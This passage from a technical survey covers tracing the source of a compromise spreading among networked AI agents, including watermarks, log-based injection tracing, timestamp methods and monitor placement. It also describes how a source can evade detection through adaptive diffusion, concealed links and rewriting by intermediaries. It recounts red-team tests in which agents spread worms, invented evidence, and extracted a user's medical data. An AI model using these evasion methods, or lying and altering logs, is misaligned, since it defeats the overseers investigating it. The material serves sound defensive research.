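Rewriting weakens the marks because it replaces the tokens that carry them. Accuracy fell by 2.4% after the text was translated into French and back, by 5.3% after the same was done with Chinese, and by 5.6% after a tenth of the passages were replaced with unmarked text. The auditor already knew where each passage began and ended, which made these tests easier. Nian and colleagues did not test a full paraphrase by another language model, and they expect heavier rewriting to weaken the marks further.

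The marks identify the agent that chose the words, which limits what they can reveal about a source. If C restates B's malicious instruction in its own words, the new passage carries C's mark. If C copies the instruction exactly, the tokens should still fit B's key, so every exact copy would point back to B. But if B had copied the instruction from a web page, no copy would carry any agent's mark. These predictions follow from the method's design, and the experiments did not test them. The marks also show only the order of passages in the final text, which can differ from the order in which agents influenced one another.

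### Following injected content back to its entry point

When detailed logs survive, an investigator can work backwards from a harmful action to the content that caused it. This is difficult because harmful actions often have no visible connection to one another. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a user has asked to download a software release and upload it to a repository. A malicious instruction on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read its email, verify an account and clear its working memory. Between these actions, the agent continues with the user's task. The command that clears the memory takes no input, so an investigator who followed data from one command to the next would never connect it to the web page.

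AgentTracer uses a language model to identify which page, email or file led to each action, based on the agent's recorded reasoning. It examines the part of the log between the harmful action and the user request before it. The system then checks the type, target and any conditions of each action against what the user's request allowed. Starting from the harmful action, it follows the chain of unauthorised actions back to the first one. If outside content prompted that first action, the system reports the content and the line of the log where the agent first read it.

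Yao and colleagues tested this on 600 logs of successful attacks, half from each of two benchmarks. They hid the attacks among five months of ordinary activity, with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Exact log line of the entry point found | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Malicious actions recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
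| Reported actions that were malicious | 91.1% | 96.0% |

The average accuracy in finding the entry point is 94.2%, which is 18–54% better than existing methods. This accuracy depends on complete, unaltered logs that include the agent's reasoning, and many errors occurred when the language model misread that reasoning. The search goes back only to the most recent user request, so it would also miss the original entry point if the agent had saved the instruction to memory during an earlier task.

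A trace of this kind covers one agent. The agent's log includes the files it read, so the trace can reveal a link through a shared file that a map of messages leaves out. But if the harmful content came from another agent, the investigator has to repeat the trace in that agent's log, and so on back to the source. If each trace were right 94.2% of the time and the errors were independent, three traces in a row would all be right 84% of the time, and five would all be right 74% of the time.

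## How much do timestamps help?

An investigator with a complete and accurate log of which agent compromised which, and when, can identify the source without inference. The source is the only compromised agent that no other agent compromised. It also has the earliest compromise time, so the investigator can use the timestamps to check the answer.

Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020), in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*, point out that collecting timestamps is costly and records are usually sparse. Most research therefore assumes a few monitors, which are agents or links where someone records when the compromise arrives.

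### Removing the unknown start

An investigator can learn almost nothing about the source from a single arrival time, because they don't know when the compromise began. If the compromise takes about ten minutes to cross each link, a monitor reached at 10:00 could be one link from a source that started at 09:50 or five links from one that started at 09:10.

Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli (2012), in *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks*, remove the unknown start by subtraction. In their model, the delays on different links are independent and normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The arrival time $t_k$ at monitor $k$ is the start time plus the delays along the path from the source. Subtracting $t_1$ from the other arrival times cancels the start time. If agent $s$ were the source, the expected value of $t_k - t_1$ would be

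$$\mu\,\bigl(\ell(s,k) - \ell(s,1)\bigr),$$

where $\ell(s,k)$ is the number of links between $s$ and monitor $k$.

The differences are correlated. If the compromise reached monitor 1 unusually late, all of them are too small, and treating them as separate evidence would count the same delay several times. The covariance matrix $\Lambda$ corrects for this. Its entry for monitors $k$ and $i$ is $\sigma^2$ times the number of links shared by the paths from monitor 1 to $k$ and from monitor 1 to $i$. On a tree, this matrix is the same for every suspect.

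If $\mathbf{d}$ is the list of observed differences and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ is the list expected from suspect $s$, the log-likelihood of $s$ is $-\tfrac12(\mathbf{d}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_s)^T\Lambda^{-1}(\mathbf{d}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_s)$ plus a constant. Expanding this and dropping the part that doesn't depend on $s$ leaves a score for each suspect:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_s^{T}\,\Lambda^{-1}\left(\mathbf{d}-\tfrac12\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_s\right).$$

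The estimate is the suspect with the highest score. The monitors in this model also record which neighbour the compromise came from. This rules out every agent on the other side of the monitor. On a tree with these delays, no other method is right more often.

A chain of $L$ links with a monitor at each end shows how accurate this is. If the source is $x$ links from the left end, the expected difference between the right and left arrival times is $\mu(L-2x)$, so the estimate is

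$$\hat{x} = \frac12\left(L - \frac{t_{\text{right}} - t_{\text{left}}}{\mu}\right), \qquad \text{with standard deviation } \frac{\sigma\sqrt{L}}{2\mu}.$$

Suppose a chain has ten links with a mean delay of ten minutes, and the compromise reaches the left end at 09:40 and the right end at 10:20. The 40-minute difference corresponds to four links, so the estimated source is three links from the left end and seven from the right. If $\sigma$ is three minutes, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.47 links, and the agent nearest the estimate is the source about 71% of the time. If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, as it does for the exponential delays of the SI model, the standard deviation is 1.6 links and the nearest agent is the source only about 25% of the time. That is still much better than the 9% chance each of the eleven agents would have given only a snapshot of the fully compromised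 chain.

A third monitor in the middle of the chain would show which half contains the source and reduce the distance between the relevant monitors to five links. With $\sigma$ at three minutes, the standard deviation would drop to 0.34 links and the success rate would rise to about 86%.

In networks with loops, Pinto and colleagues assume that spread follows the shortest paths, as Shah and Zaman do for snapshots. Zhan and colleagues describe later work showing that this assumption can make the predicted arrival times too late.

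Pinto and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks of 100 nodes, with a mean delay four times the standard deviation. They counted how many monitors it needed to find the source 90% of the time.

| Network | Monitors at the best-connected nodes | Monitors at random nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollonian (very strong hubs) | 4% | 25% |
| Barabási-Albert (strong hubs) | 18% | 41% |
| Random links | 32–34% | 44–49% |

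They also applied it to a cholera outbreak in South Africa in 2000, using daily case reports from a random 20% of communities along a river system. The estimate was on average less than four links from the first community to report cases. That community may not have been the true source, because reporting lags behind infection.

If the same source starts several independent outbreaks, the random delays average out. Ten outbreaks on the ten-link chain would reduce the error from 1.6 links to 0.5. Pinto and colleagues prove that on a tree, as the number of outbreaks grows, the detection probability approaches its value for fixed delays at least exponentially fast. That value can be below 1, because if the monitors are badly placed, some suspects may be impossible to tell apart even without random delays.

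### How many monitors are enough

To see how much depends on placement alone, suppose that every link takes exactly the same time but the start is unknown. Two monitors $x$ and $y$ distinguish suspects $u$ and $v$ if

$$\ell(u,x) - \ell(u,y) \ne \ell(v,x) - \ell(v,y).$$

The double metric dimension of a network is the smallest number of monitors that distinguishes every pair of suspects. Chen, Hu and Wang (2014), in *Approximability of the Minimum Weighted Doubly Resolving Set Problem*, prove that a tree needs monitors only at its leaves, the agents with one link, but needs one at every leaf. Monitors at all the leaves are enough because any two agents lie on a path between two leaves. Without a monitor at a leaf, the other monitors can't distinguish it from its only neighbour, because everything the leaf sends passes through that neighbour and reaches every monitor exactly one step later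 than if the neighbour had sent it first.

In a fully connected group, any two agents without monitors are both one link from every monitor, so a compromise starting at either one produces the same arrival times. Such a group of $n$ agents therefore needs $n-1$ monitors. *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs*, by Cáceres, Hernando and colleagues, shows that no network of $n \geq 3$ agents needs more than this.

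| Arrangement of $n$ agents ($n \ge 4$) | Monitors if the start is unknown | Monitors if the start is known |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way chain | 2 | 1 |
| Hub with $n-1$ outer agents | $n-1$ | $n-2$ |
| Fully connected group | $n-1$ | $n-1$ |

Knowing the start time of the compromise barely helps in a hub or a fully connected group, but it can help a lot in other networks. Chen and colleagues describe a tree of $n$ agents that needs only two monitors if the start time is known, but $n/2$ if it is unknown.

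These results mean that finding the source in a network of one orchestrator and ten outer agents takes ten clocks, one at each outer agent. A clock at the orchestrator adds nothing, because whichever outer agent is the source, the compromise reaches the orchestrator first and the other outer agents one step later. But if the orchestrator also records who sent it the compromise, that record is enough to identify the source, which is either the outer agent that sent it or, if no agent did, the orchestrator itself. This is consistent with Lecomte and colleagues, who expected direction to be more informative than distance in a star network. It also helps explain why Pinto and colleagues, whose monitors record senders, got good results from monitoring hubs.

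Investigators need fewer monitors if they accept a short list of suspects instead of a single name. *Reducing Sensor Requirements by Relaxing the Network Metric Dimension* (2025) finds that this greatly reduces the number needed on random trees and several real networks. It saves few monitors in a hub network when the start time is unknown, because outer agents without monitors can't be told apart from the orchestrator or from each other. Removing the monitors from three outer agents therefore leaves a group of four indistinguishable suspects.

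### Placing monitors when delays vary

Often there is only enough money to monitor some of the agents. *Observer Placement for Source Localization* (Spinelli, Celis and Thiran, 2016) shows that if delays are fixed and all $n$ agents are equally likely to be the source, the probability of finding it is $q/n$, where $q$ is the number of groups of suspects that the monitors can distinguish. If five of the ten outer agents have monitors with clocks, there are six groups: each monitored agent on its own, and the orchestrator together with the other five. The success rate is then 6/11, or about 55%.

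The method for nearly fixed delays adds one monitor at a time, choosing the one that creates the most new groups. When delays vary a lot, two suspects in different groups can still be hard to tell apart, because the noise in the difference between two arrival times grows with the length of the path between the monitors. A second method therefore aims to put as many agents as possible on a short path between two monitors.

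They compared the two methods on networks of 120 people on a university campus, 1,020 people exchanging online messages, and 1,259 points on California roads. They monitored between 5% and 9% of nodes, just enough to find the source every time when there was no noise. Above a certain level of noise, the short-path method did better on the campus and road networks. It made no improvement on the message network, where no two people were more than five links apart. Teams of AI agents are usually at least as compact, so spreading out their monitors probably wouldn't help much.

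Both methods beat the usual rules, such as monitoring the nodes that the largest number of shortest paths pass through. Finding the best placement is computationally hard in large networks, but a small team of agents has few enough options to try them all. For example, there are only 15,504 ways to choose which five of twenty agents to monitor.

Zhan and colleagues note that the best monitor placement for finding the source can be poor for raising an early alarm. On a long chain, two monitors at the ends can identify the source when delays are fixed, but a compromise that starts in the middle takes a long time to reach either one. In a hub, a monitor at the orchestrator catches any compromise within one step of its start, but the monitor's timestamps can't show which outer agent sent it.

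### Choosing the next log to read

An investigator can manage with even fewer monitors by choosing each one after seeing what the previous ones recorded. For AI agents, this usually means choosing which agent's log to read next, which works only if the agents kept logs.

Lecomte and colleagues calculated how many monitors are needed on a chain of $n$ agents, assuming the start time is known and the mean delay is one unit. A reading $d$ links from the source has a variance of $d\sigma^2$, so it gives the distance reliably only up to about $1/\sigma^2$ links. Monitors chosen in advance have to be about that close together, so their number grows in proportion to $n\sigma^2$. If the investigator chooses them one at a time, the number grows only in proportion to $\log\log n$ for a given level of noise.

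Moving closer to the source after each reading greatly reduces the number of logs needed. On a chain of a million agents with $\sigma = 0.5$, a reading from the far end gives the source's position with a standard deviation of about 500 links. A log about 500 links from the source reduces this to about 11, and one about 11 links away reduces it to less than 2. Even with a few extra readings to settle the direction and check the last candidates, the investigator needs only a handful of logs. Choosing monitors in advance would require on the order of 250,000.

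Long chains are an unusually favourable case. Lecomte and colleagues cite a proof by Ódor and Thiran that in random networks with fixed delays, choosing monitors one at a time reduces the number needed only by a constant factor.

*Back to the Source* (Spinelli, Celis and Thiran, 2017) presents a method that searches while the outbreak is still spreading and doesn't assume a known start time. It begins with a few permanent monitors. When delays are fixed, the first alarm limits the suspects to agents closer to that monitor than to any other. The method then repeatedly adds a monitor at whichever agent should narrow the search most. With a limited number of extra monitors, its success rate was about 75%, compared with about 5% when the same number were chosen in advance. Without a limit, it found the source by monitoring about 3% of nodes, whereas many methods that fix their monitors in advance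 need more than 30%.

An agent that is still clean also provides evidence. Suppose the compromise takes ten minutes to cross each link, the first alarm came at 10:00, and an agent checked at 10:30 is clean. The source must then be more than three links farther from that agent than from the alarm. This inference is weaker if the agent may have resisted the instruction.

### When recorded times mislead

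Arrival-time methods assume that delays reflect distance, but many AI agents act on a schedule. Suppose A, B and C form a row, and B is compromised at 09:00 and writes to both neighbours immediately. A reads its messages at five minutes to every hour and C at five past, so their logs show C compromised at 09:05 and A at 09:55. An investigator who knows only that messages wait 30 minutes on average would put the source 1.8 links from A, close to C.

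With the schedules, the investigator can rule out A, because a compromise that started there at 09:55 couldn't have reached C at 09:05. B and C both remain possible, since a compromise that started at C at 09:05 would also have reached A at 09:55. Schedules can also make the source easier to find. If all agents wake at the same moment and always pass the compromise on in their next turn, it takes exactly one cycle to cross each link, so there is no noise in the timing.

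Batching makes each timestamp less precise. If a system processes messages once an hour, the recorded arrival can be up to an hour late, an error with a standard deviation of 17 minutes. On the ten-link chain with ten-minute delays, two independent errors of this size contribute 1.2 links to the error in the source's estimated position, compared with 0.47 links from the delays themselves. Agents that receive the compromise in the same batch also have the same timestamp, so the log doesn't show which received it first.

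Dormant instructions cause a more serious problem because an agent can act on them long after receiving them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a hypothetical company whose agents carry a destructive rule in a shared memory record or an add-on. The agents behave normally for months, until an ordinary-looking email contains the combination of topics that activates the rule. The email's sender need not be the person who planted the rule. Matsuoka found no public report of the complete scenario up to August 2026, although researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

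Suppose B receives such a rule on Monday and passes it to C on Tuesday and D on Wednesday. On Friday, all three receive the email, and D happens to read it first. A monitor that records the first harmful action would point to D, because the times of these actions depend only on when each agent reads the email. Collecting more of these times wouldn't help. To trace the rule to B, investigators could use records of when it first appeared in each agent's memory or files, which version histories may preserve.

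Clocks can also disagree. Zhan and colleagues note that subtracting timestamps removes an error shared by all monitors, but not an error in one monitor's clock. On the ten-link chain, if the clock at one end is 20 minutes fast, the estimated origin moves by one link. Averaging over repeated outbreaks doesn't remove this error, because the clock is wrong by the same amount each time. Message logs that record both sending and receipt times can expose the problem, because a message that appears to arrive before it was sent means at least one clock is wrong.

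### Why early detection helps

Early detection helps most when the investigator has only a snapshot, because a snapshot usually becomes less informative as the outbreak grows. For random networks in which nodes can recover, Shah and colleagues estimate that accurate detection becomes impossible after a time of about

$$t_{\max} \sim \frac{\log N}{\gamma\,(R_0 - 1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $\gamma$ is the recovery rate and $R_0$ is again the average number of further cases that each case causes. This is roughly how long an exponentially growing outbreak takes to fill the network. If 10% of compromised agents recover per hour and $R_0$ is 3, it comes to 23 hours for 100 agents and 46 hours for 10,000. A network a hundred times larger gives the investigator only twice as long. The formula is an approximation, so it is better used to compare networks than to set a deadline.

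In simulations, accuracy is generally higher early in an outbreak. *Individual-based approach to epidemic processes on arbitrary dynamic contact networks* (2015) reports finding the source in more than 80% of cases when the outbreak was not too large. The method had the state of every individual and a complete record of who met whom and when.

The decline in accuracy is not always steady. In *Inferring Spatial Source of Disease Outbreaks using Maximum Entropy* (2021), accuracy was high early in the epidemic, fell as it progressed, and peaked again at an advanced stage. A very early snapshot can also contain too little evidence if many agents are unobserved. Zhan and colleagues describe a study by Shi and colleagues in which the effect of waiting depended on the network and the share of nodes observed.

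Arrival times don't lose their value in this way. Pinto and colleagues' method still works after every agent has been compromised, because the times record how the outbreak began. The earliest times are usually the most useful, since the compromise had passed through fewer random delays by then. Zhan and colleagues describe a faster version of the method that uses only the earliest arrivals. But systems that delete logs after a fixed period lose these records first. If agents keep logs for seven days and operators discover a compromise on the tenth day, the logs from the first three days are gone, and the remaining times may show only how the compromise moved between relays.

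## Can a source that behaves like an ordinary agent be identified?

In the susceptible-infected (SI) model, the source already passes the compromise along each link at the same rate as any other compromised agent, so investigators can find it only from its position in the outbreak and the times at which agents became compromised. A source that could influence its position and those times could remove that evidence too.

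The argument can be written as a ratio of likelihoods. Let $c$ stand for the agents' conduct, such as what they write and how often, and $x$ for the positions and times of the compromises. For two suspects $s$ and $s'$,

$$\frac{P(c,x\mid s)}{P(c,x\mid s')} = \frac{P(x\mid s)}{P(x\mid s')}\times\frac{P(c\mid x,s)}{P(c\mid x,s')}.$$

If sources and relays behave alike, the last factor is 1, and behavior can't distinguish the suspects. If the source can also make the ratio for position and timing equal to 1, the evidence leaves the prior unchanged, and no algorithm can improve on it.

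The logic is valid, but it needs strong assumptions. The record must have gaps, because a complete log would give the source away.

The source must also match the relays in everything an investigator can observe, and sending few messages may not achieve this. *Who started this rumor?* (Bellet, Guerraoui and Hendrikx, 2019) describes a source that tells one other node a rumour and then stops sending messages, while every other node keeps repeating it. In a large network, an observer can identify this source with high probability, because no other node sends one message and then stops for many rounds.

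Finally, position and timing depend on what the relays do, so the source needs some control over them.

### Moving the source away from the centre

Research on anonymous messaging shows what a source could achieve if it fully controlled the relays. *Spy vs. Spy* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2014) is about protecting people who write sensitive messages from an observer, such as a government, that can see who has received a message but not when or from whom. In the terms used here, the observer has a snapshot and the writer is the source.

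Snapshot methods work because an ordinary outbreak grows roughly evenly around its source. Under adaptive diffusion, which Fanti and colleagues propose, the outbreak grows evenly around a different node, called the virtual source. The true source passes this role to a neighbour in the first step. The role may then move again, always farther from the true source. When it moves, the outbreak grows on the side away from the true source until it is symmetric around the new virtual source.

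On an infinite regular tree with $d$ links per agent, there are $d(d-1)^{h-1}$ agents at distance $h$ from the centre. Fanti and colleagues choose the random moves so that the source is at distance $h$ with probability proportional to $(d-1)^{h-1}$. Each layer's probability therefore grows in step with its size, and every agent except the centre is equally likely to be the source. For trees with three or more links per agent, they prove that after $T$ steps the best possible estimator finds the source with probability at most

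$$\frac{d-2}{2(d-1)^{(T+1)/2}-d}.$$

With three links per agent, an outbreak contains 3,070 agents after 20 steps. The rumor center would be the source 25% of the time under ordinary spread, but here it never is. Each of the other 3,069 agents has the same chance of being the source, about 0.03%. A list with a 90% chance of containing the source needs 2,763 names, compared with at most 22 under ordinary spread.

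Hiding slows the outbreak. A compromise that crossed every link at the first opportunity would reach the same 3,070 agents in 10 steps instead of 20.

Later snapshots of the same outbreak help slightly, unlike under the SI model, because the centre's later moves depend on how far it already is from the source. In this example, they raise the detection probability to at most 0.5%.

### Uneven networks and loops

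The probabilities are equal only if the tree is regular. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2015) considers a tree where agents generally have five links, but those on one route from the centre to the edge have only two or three. The virtual source had fewer agents to move to at each step along this route, so it was more likely to take this route than any other. After 20 steps, the outbreak contains about 466,000 agents. The agent at the end of the route has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the source, but that is about 450 times what it would be if every agent were equally likely.

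Networks with loops are harder to analyse. Fanti and colleagues prove a similar result for an infinite grid, but only if nodes know their direction from one another. They also simulated the method on a network of 9,502 Facebook users. Even an observer who knew which pairs of users had passed the message between them rarely identified the author. However, the estimator used in the simulation only approximated the best one and considered only users at the edge of the group the message had reached.

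All these results hold only if every recipient follows the plan. Real agents may refuse an instruction, wait for their next turn or leave out part of the text, and any of these would disturb the symmetry. None of the laboratory outbreaks described earlier involved this kind of coordination.

### What monitors still reveal

Monitors that record when a compromise arrives and which agent sent it limit how well any source can hide. Suppose each agent other than the source is a monitor with probability $p$. A simple rule is to name as the source the agent that sent the compromise to the first monitor it reached. The first agent that the source contacts is a monitor with probability $p$, so this rule finds the source with at least that probability, however the compromise spreads.

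Under ordinary spread, the rule does much better. If a compromise crosses each link with probability $q$ per step and every agent has $d$ links, Fanti and colleagues show that the detection probability exceeds

$$1-(1-qp)^d.$$

With 20 links per agent, 10% of agents acting as monitors and $q = 0.5$, this is 64%. For adaptive diffusion in the same network, their exact formula gives about 15% for the best possible estimator. Adaptive diffusion therefore hides the source well when few agents are monitors, but this advantage disappears as $p$ approaches 1. A company that runs all the agents can monitor every one of them, which an observer of a social network can rarely do.

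The coordination needed to hide the source can also expose it. On a chain, the simplest version of adaptive diffusion sends the distance to the source along with the message, so monitors that read this number can identify the source with certainty. Fanti and colleagues designed another version that doesn't send the distance. In their simulations with monitors at both ends of a chain of $n$ agents, the probability of detecting the source fell only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, about as slowly as under ordinary spread.

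### How much ordinary gossip hides

A source may be hard to find even if it makes no special effort to hide. In the gossip protocols that Bellet and colleagues study, any node can contact any other, and each message goes to a randomly chosen node. Monitors see only the messages they receive and the order of those messages.

The measure of privacy is $\delta$, the most that the probability of anything the monitors might record can change when the source changes. It is 0 when the monitors learn nothing about the source and 1 when two possible sources never produce the same record. With two equally likely suspects, the best method identifies the source with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. The following table assumes 10% of nodes are monitors.

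| What a node does after sending the rumour | $\delta$ | Best accuracy with two suspects | Spreading time for $n$ nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps sending | approaches 1 in large networks | approaches 100% | order $\log n$ |
| Stops with probability 90% after each message | at most 0.19 | at most 59.5% | order $\log n$, roughly ten times slower |
| Stops after one message | 0.10 | 55% | order $n\log n$ |

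A node that has stopped starts again if it receives the rumour again.

The top row shows that gossip can expose its source, contrary to a common belief. In a large network, a source that keeps sending will almost certainly contact a monitor before the rumour reaches any other particular node. An investigator with two suspects can therefore pick the one that contacted a monitor first. With thousands of suspects, the choice is harder because many nodes that received the rumour early will also have contacted monitors early.

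No gossip protocol hides the source better than one in which each node sends only one message. After the source sends its first message, the rest of the spread doesn't depend on which node was the source. If all $n$ nodes are initially equally likely to be the source, no method can justify more than $(f+1)/n$ confidence in any suspect, where $f$ is the number of monitors. With ten monitors among 100 nodes, this limit is 11%.

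*On the Inherent Anonymity of Gossiping* (Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to networks where nodes can contact only their neighbours. It proves that no gossip protocol can guarantee the source meaningful privacy in a poorly connected network. In well-connected networks, some protocols give the source real protection, but protocols that spread information faster protect it less.

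Many teams of agents are poorly connected in this sense. If a team communicates only through an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator disconnects all the other agents from one another, and a monitor at the orchestrator that records senders can identify the source. Removing a single agent also disconnects an infinite tree. Adaptive diffusion can still hide the source on a tree from an investigator who has only a snapshot, because a snapshot involves no monitors.

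### Repeated incidents

Even the best hiding becomes less effective when the same source starts repeated incidents. In the example of the 100 nodes with ten monitors, where each node sends one message and stops, the first message to reach a monitor has an 11% chance of coming from the source and a 1% chance of coming from each of the other 89 unmonitored nodes. If the same source starts 50 independent outbreaks, it will be the first to contact a monitor 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.5 times for each of the others. The combined record would probably point to the source, even though a single incident provides little evidence.

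Using several outbreaks to identify a source requires the investigator to know that they share one. Fanti and colleagues leave open how quickly linked outbreaks would expose a source that uses adaptive diffusion. The method can't identify a source that starts only one outbreak, and waiting for 50 outbreaks would take a long time.

### A game between source and investigator

An investigator who expects the source to hide can search more widely, and a source that expects a wide search can shape the spread so that it ends up farther from the center of the outbreak. *Infection Spreading and Source Identification* (Luo, Tay and Leng, 2015) models this as a game on a tree. The investigator takes a snapshot once the outbreak passes a certain size, then examines every compromised agent within a chosen distance of the Jordan center. Each examination counts against the investigator. The source sets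 how fast the compromise crosses each link, up to a maximum speed. It gains from each compromised agent and is penalized if the search includes it.

The distance between the source and the center is at most half the distance the compromise could have travelled, and each extra link between them makes the outbreak smaller. Luo and colleagues' formula for regular trees gives the following results for three links per agent and ten steps.

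| Source's distance from the center | Agents compromised | Agents to examine to include the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,070 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,534 | 4 |
| 2 | 766 | 10 |
| 3 | 382 | 22 |
| 4 | 190 | 46 |
| 5 | 94 | 94 |

Luo and colleagues prove that the source has only two sensible choices. It can spread at full speed and accept being found at the center, or it can stay exactly one link outside the search. Staying farther away would reduce the number of compromised agents without making the source safer. If the investigator examines the ten agents within two links, the source has to stay three links away to escape, which reduces the outbreak from 3,070 agents to 382. A wide search can therefore limit the damage even when it doesn't find the source.

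In any stable outcome of the game, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, the investigator examines only the center, and the source is either there or one link away. The source can safely stay one link away when examining the center's neighbours would take more effort than finding the source is worth. When searching takes little effort and the penalty for the source is high, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because a wider search gives the source a reason to move farther out, which in turn gives the investigator a reason to widen the search again.

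The rules allow the investigator to search only outwards from the center, so a source three links away escapes a search of radius two. Without this rule, an investigator who expected the source to be there could examine just the 12 agents exactly three links away. Adaptive diffusion makes the source's position less predictable by choosing its distance from the center at random. Luo and colleagues also assume that nobody monitors the agents continuously, since the problem would otherwise be trivial.

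### Changing the apparent network

A source can also hide after the outbreak by changing how the network appears. In *Social diffusion sources can escape detection*, Waniek, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) let a source add fake infected nodes or change its own apparent links. They measured how far it fell in the rankings of several detection methods, including rumor centrality.

Finding the best way for a source to hide has been proved NP-complete in 11 of the 12 combinations of detection method and type of change analysed, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the network grows. This difficulty gives investigators little protection, because a source only needs to hide well enough to avoid being identified. In simulations, simple rules of thumb greatly lowered the source's ranking among suspects.

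Concealed links hindered the investigator more than fake nodes did. Hiding one link usually lowered the source's ranking as much as adding several fake nodes, and sometimes dozens. Adding false links often made the source more conspicuous. Waniek and colleagues therefore recommend looking for concealed links before fake nodes. They also found that hiding usually worked better when the investigator's map was less complete.

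Sources were harder to find in dense networks and in networks with strong hubs, even when they did nothing to hide. In sparse networks of 100,000 nodes without strong hubs, the source usually ranked first when it did nothing to hide, and hiding was much less effective than in networks of 1,000 nodes.

Most of these simulations started from well-connected nodes, which centrality-based methods already tend to rank highly. The simulations also assume that the source can change the investigator's map of the network. Waniek and colleagues note that a source can't hide its links from a platform administrator who has logs of all activity. An AI agent could therefore hide in this way only if it could give false testimony or alter the logs.

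### Tests on a live platform

Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes 2026 tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. A timer woke the agents every few minutes, and they could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade and make payments. The conditions were very different from those in the theorems. Agents could look one another up in a directory, so there was no tree with a centre for the source to move away from. The attacker didn't coordinate the timing of the spread, and some agents refused to cooperate. The researchers demonstrated attacks but did not measure how often an investigator would find the source.

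In one test, an attacker sent a single agent a message asking it to hand over private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then a snapshot would not help locate the source, but an ordered log of the messages would identify it.

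This worm resembles the gossip protocol that hides the source best, in which each node sends one message and stops. But that protocol's guarantee holds only if each node picks its recipient at random. The worm's message reached all six agents without a repeat, which would happen only about 4% of the time if each agent picked one of the other five at random. The agents were therefore probably not choosing at random, and an investigator who knew their preferences could use them as evidence of the source.

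In another test, an attacker called Alice got an agent called Bob to post a false claim about a third agent, then encouraged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of whom invented evidence, and Bob wrote 108 of the comments. Bob was the first to make the claim publicly and the most active, and nothing in the public activity pointed to Alice, so an investigator who saw only the forum would probably identify Bob as the source.

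Agents that pretend to be independent can also leave traces. In a third test, the attacker controlled three agents that posed as separate auditors and vouched for one another. They used different wording and staggered their messages, but one victim received all three messages within eight seconds. An investigator who saw this in a log of arrival times would have reason to check whether the same person controlled all three agents.

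The clearest case of a hidden instigator involved only one intermediary. Alice asked an agent called Charlie to act as an "onboarding buddy" for Bob and report back. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, so the messages Bob received contained no trace of Alice. Over five messages, Bob disclosed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact, which Charlie passed to Alice.

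Here the rewriting by Charlie, the intermediary, hid the source without the careful timing that adaptive diffusion requires, so comparing the wording of messages would not lead from Bob back to Alice. But Alice had messaged Charlie directly before Charlie wrote to Bob, so a record of both conversations would reveal the connection. Microsoft concludes that this pattern can be seen only by tracing messages across the whole network, and recommends that platforms keep clear records of which agents told what to whom.

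## What if agents lie or the records have been altered?

A compromised agent that lies gives the investigator false evidence, whereas one that only hides leaves accurate evidence that fits many suspects. The lying agent might deny having seen the malicious instruction, name the wrong agent as its sender or accuse a clean agent, and the logs needed to check its claims may be incomplete or altered.

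### When agents test one another

In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien studied a similar problem in computers with many processors. In their model, the PMC model, named after their initials, units test one another. A working unit always reports the result correctly, while a faulty unit may report anything. For AI agents, a test could mean reading another agent's recent messages and memory files. The investigator looks for every set of faulty units that could explain the reports. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) calls such a set consistent with the reports. If only one set is consistent, the investigator knows which units are faulty.

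Suppose A, B, C and D all test one another, and at most two of them are compromised. A and B vouch for each other and accuse C and D, while C and D vouch for each other and accuse A and B. Either pair could be lying. Both cases involve two liars and produce the same twelve reports, so no method can determine from them which pair is compromised.

A fifth agent, E, can break the tie. Suppose E vouches for A and B and accuses C and D. If A and B were the liars, E would have to be lying too, which would make three compromised agents. The limit is two, so C and D are compromised.

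The same argument works for any limit $t$ on the number of compromised agents. A network of $2t$ or fewer agents can be split into two groups of at most $t$ agents each. If each group vouches for its own members and accuses the other's, the investigator can't tell which group is lying. Identifying up to $t$ compromised agents therefore requires at least $2t+1$ agents.

Each agent also needs at least $t$ testers. Suppose an agent has only $t-1$ testers, all compromised. They can give the same reports whether or not the agent is compromised, and if it is, it can behave like a clean one. Either way, at most $t$ agents are compromised, so the investigator can't tell which case is true. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) credits Hakimi and Amin with proving both conditions in 1974.

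If every agent tests every other, $2t+1$ agents are also enough. An agent is compromised exactly when more than $t$ others accuse it, because at most $t$ liars can accuse a clean agent, while at least $t+1$ clean agents accuse each compromised one.

With fewer tests, a group can meet both conditions and still leave doubt about which agents are compromised. Suppose at most two of five agents are compromised, only A and C test B, and only A and B test C. If B and C accuse each other, the compromised pair could be A and B or A and C. *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) gives the exact requirement, which Dahbura and Masson proved. The investigator can tell two possible sets of liars apart only if an agent outside both sets tests an agent that belongs to just one of them. Here D and E are outside both sets, but neither tests B or C.

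The investigator can still narrow the search. If D and E both accuse A, at least one of them is telling the truth, because B or C is already one of the two liars. A is therefore compromised, and a list of A, B and C is certain to contain both liars. *Diagnosabilities of regular networks* describes this approach, known as pessimistic diagnosis, which allows a few clean agents on the list to ensure that it includes every compromised one.

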